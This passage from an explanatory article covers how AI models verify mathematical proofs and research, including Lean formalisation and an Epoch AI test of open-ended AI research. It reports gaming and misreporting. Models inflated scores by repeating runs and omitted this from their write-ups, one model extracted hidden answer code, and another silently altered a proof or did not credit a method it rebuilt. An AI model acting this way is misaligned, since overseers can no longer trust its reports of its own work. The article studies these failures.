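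They added it because they noticed that even models that write good solutions "often struggle to reliably assess the correctness" of those solutions without a reference answer. Shao and colleagues saw the same problem in their proof writer.

That observation is hard to reconcile with another remark in the Meituan report, that verification is the easier task and typically earns higher rewards. But a model can earn high rewards without verifying well. If it solves only 10% of a set of hard problems, it can judge 90% of its attempts correctly by calling them all wrong. The developers seem to have had such shortcuts in mind. They emphasise difficult cases during verification and tie the influence of the model's verdicts to the quality of its solutions, so that it cannot gain much by checking alone.

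### What a proof checker guarantees

DeepSeek's grader can be wrong about a proof, and the usual way to remove that doubt is to use a proof checker such as Lean. Lean is a language for writing mathematics as code, together with a program that checks the code. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. This kind of check covers every inference, while programs that recompute the sums in a solution cover only the arithmetic.

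When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and axioms in the code. A further check is needed to make sure that nobody has added a convenient axiom or used the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, but a program can do this. If the proof passes, its validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how confident they were, so a model can use Lean to check its work without relying on its own judgement.

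Until recently, the obstacle was the labour of translating ordinary mathematics into code. Models can now do much of this translation, which researchers call autoformalisation. Quanta Magazine reported that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks in May 2026 was full of errors. By early September, a group of Anthropic's agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. The company Axiom Math later formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. In the process, it reported finding 96 minor errors in 47 published papers, all presumably missed by human reviewers.

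Formal checking can also be applied to new results, such as the proof of the local smoothing conjecture. The conjecture concerns how sharply waves can focus, and proving it also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI's models found a proof on October 18, 2026, and formalised it in Lean the next day, so accepting the theorem doesn't depend on the models' assessment of their own reasoning. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the proof along with results in computer science and physics, nevertheless calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to work through them, since a checked proof can be correct without anyone yet understanding it.

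### When the formal version differs from the written one

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement expresses the intended meaning. For the pens problem, the right statement is 9 × 5 − 5 = 40. If a model translated the question as 9 × 5 + 5 = 50, Lean would accept that too, because it is true. Definitions can cause subtler errors, since a familiar-looking statement can mean something different in Lean. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 5 − 9 is 0.

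Checking that a formal statement matches the original problem is much less work than checking a proof, but a person still has to do it. OpenAI published a large set of results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* on October 6, 2026. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems, 42% of which came with a complete Lean proof. They noted that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A release can make this check easier. The one described in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists its twelve main statements with the axioms behind each, so a reader can check the translation by reading those instead of 249 pages.

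Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may differ from the written one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to write in Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which at x = 0 gives −1 instead of 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. The claim was true and the formal proof sound, but the written argument was still wrong, much like Attempt B.

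The usual procedure encourages such repairs. A model rewrites its code until Lean accepts it, and no step checks the code against the written argument. If that argument is wrong, a faithful translation will never pass, so the model can finish only by changing the argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind in OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the written proof bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the code replaces an estimate from the written proof with a different one, which it proves by a different method.

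Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that the code cannot verify lemmas it does not contain, so the written proof needs the same review as any other. Two examples, which took careful manual work to confirm, give little indication of how often such differences occur. These differences may be getting easier to find. When asked about the lemma on derivatives, GPT-6 Astra located the discrepancy in under four minutes, although the question had suggested that there might be one.

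The paper also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do in general. If so, no algorithm can guarantee a faithful translation of every text. But this argument concerns the worst case, and experts' acceptance of the Fermat formalisation suggests that many translations are good enough in practice.

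Training with a reward from Lean makes the formal proof trustworthy, but not the explanation beside it. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written argument or train another model on it, though not to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true.

### Research with no reliable checker

In much research, no program can decide whether an idea is new or an experiment was fair. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research ability use narrow tasks with easily verified results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a more open-ended test by the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model that would beat a strong existing one. For comparison, the researchers used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method invented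 by humans in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it also slowed training, and after similar amounts of time, the legitimate part of its gain was only 15% of SDPO's. That part seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

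Both models overstated what they had achieved. When progress stalled, they repeated almost identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest results. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will make a useless method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 mentioned its repeated runs only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both write-ups also described the new methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

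The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Yet the models omitted or barely mentioned this problem in their reports, so better error detection would not have fixed the failure. It differs from the failure in premise 2, where a model misses a mistake because its checking has the same gaps as its reasoning.

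Why they did so is less clear. Owen and Bye think it was probably reward hacking, meaning that the models pursued the score instead of the task's purpose, but they don't rule out confusion or incoherent behaviour. Sol's record elsewhere fits reward hacking. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR adds that a test's prompts can affect how often models cheat.

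Newer models did somewhat better, but they probably had SDPO in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its account of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly, even though the method works. This looks more like an error of judgement, similar to a model rejecting a correct answer on review.

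The test used one research problem and a handful of models, so it cannot show how often models misreport their research. It also did not vary how the models were trained, so it provides no evidence that human feedback or self-verification caused the behaviour. It does show that a model's written account of its work can be less accurate than its private assessment. A reward for honest self-assessment, like the one in DeepSeekMath-V2, might narrow that gap, but it needs a grader that can detect misleading accounts. In Epoch AI's test, researchers had to examine the submissions and read the transcripts to identify misleading accounts.
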